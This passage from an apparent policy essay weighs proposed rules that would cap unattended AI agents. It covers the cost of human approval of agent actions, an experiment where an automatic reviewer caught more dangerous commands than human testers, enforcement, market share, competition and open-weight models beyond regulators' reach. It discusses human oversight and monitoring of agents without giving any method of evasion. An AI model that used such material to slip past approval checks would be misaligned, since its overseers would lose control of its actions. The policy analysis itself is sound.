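Approval also costs money. Suppose a programmer whose time costs $60 an hour takes 15 seconds to read each request. Approving all 111 calls would take 28 minutes and cost about $28. The model's work might cost less. At Sacra's list price for Claude Opus 5.5, 2.7 million tokens of input cost $10.80, before any discount for text the model has already processed. If the agent asked only about actions outside its workspace, it would make about eight requests, which would cost $2 to approve. Most of the expense therefore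 comes from approving harmless actions, which the middle rule doesn't require.

The delay matters less when the work was already slow. The consulting firm PwC reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days with Claude, according to Sacra. If waiting for approvals added two days, the insurer would keep 58 of the 60 days saved. However, PwC sells such projects, and its figure doesn't separate the effect of the AI from that of redesigning the process.

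Most direct comparisons of supervised and unattended work are about safety. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. If that holds for ordinary users, switching Claude Code back to manual mode would make people slower without making them safer. The experiment didn't measure how much work the testers finished or how good it was, so it can't show how much output would be lost by switching.

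Companies that sell access to models could not comply by changing a setting, so they would have to police their customers. Anthropic already has trouble enforcing its terms. Sacra reports an estimate that customers who violated those terms brought in 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

### Is a large share an argument against the rule?

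Critics think a rule that prohibits a large share of the market is unworkable. Tens of millions of people would lose a tool they use every week, and companies that have built their work around agents would have to rebuild it. Many of the people affected wouldn't be programmers. In June, OpenAI counted about 20% of Codex's users, or about a million people, as knowledge workers who use it for things like reports and contracts. A government that banned so much ordinary activity would probably have to either prosecute huge numbers of people or let the law be widely ignored.

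Supporters of the rule can read the same figures as a warning that agents went from a niche product to a large part of the industry's income before anyone had shown that people could control them, and that waiting will only make a ban harder. Agent use among OpenAI's own staff may indicate where the market is heading. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) describes a company paper on the staff's shift from chatbots to agents, though all the data come from OpenAI, which sells the agents.

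A product's popularity alone doesn't determine whether it should be legal. Nearly all petrol sold in the United States contained lead when regulators began to phase it out in the 1970s, and that large share was a reason to allow time for the change. But a company would notice the loss of its coding agents on the first day, whereas drivers hardly noticed the loss of lead because refiners had other ways to make petrol that worked without it.

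The critics are right about the strict rule, which would stop agents after about a minute of harmless work. Their objection is much weaker against the lenient rule, which would affect perhaps 1% of users. The best-known products it would prohibit are less than three months old, so few businesses can depend on them yet.

The market has moved quickly towards agents, but much less of it has moved towards the open-ended agents that worry supporters most. Most of the growth has been in coding agents and ChatGPT Work, which usually finish a job and stop. Agents also can't explain all of the industry's growth. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, before Claude Code appeared in 2025.

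### Why competition turns tools into agents

The argument from competition is that an unregulated market won't keep selling only services. Suppose a company sells a program that translates contracts. A customer has to download each contract from an email, paste it in, and send back the result. A rival adds a feature that opens the email, and customers switch because it saves them a chore. Another company's program also sends the translation, and a third company's watches the inbox and does all of this without being asked. Each improvement is small and sensible, but together they turn the service into a persistent agent.

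Pricing also encourages companies to sell longer jobs. A question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 1.4 cents at Opus 5.5's list price, while the $10.80 coding job brings in more than 700 times as much. A company that earns most of its money from metered usage can therefore grow without new customers by persuading existing ones to hand over longer jobs. These companies are also starting to cite agents when they explain their results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to new models, lower prices and agents that automate customers' work.

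Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% and extended a discount on its Fable 5 model in July, within hours of OpenAI announcing that its agents had reached 7 million users, 董 reported. The two companies' products are becoming more alike. 虎嗅 describes Anthropic expanding from a coding agent into office work while OpenAI moved its coding agent into ChatGPT. Customers now get an agent with either company's product.

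The same pressure affects research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company that believes this would find it hard not to use its best agents in its own research, however cautious it is about what it sells.

This supports Shah's early prediction that agents would replace services once someone could build them. But companies may be turning their tools into agents much faster than most people want to use them that way. Competition has led OpenAI to offer agents to a billion people, and about 4% of them use Codex or ChatGPT Work in a given week. Customers also have a reason to keep jobs short, because they pay for the tokens.

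Supporters of a ban can also use the argument. If competition keeps any company from holding back alone, a law that binds all of them removes the disadvantage of being cautious. A legal cap on unattended work would have left Anthropic free to ignore OpenAI's announcement in July, since OpenAI would have faced the same cap.

A services-only rule works only among companies the law can reach. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large open-weight model suited to agents, in July 2026, and American hosting companies already offer it. An American ban could stop those hosts, but anyone with enough hardware could download the model and run it with OpenClaw. Companies that obeyed the law would then lose customers to software that no company controls.
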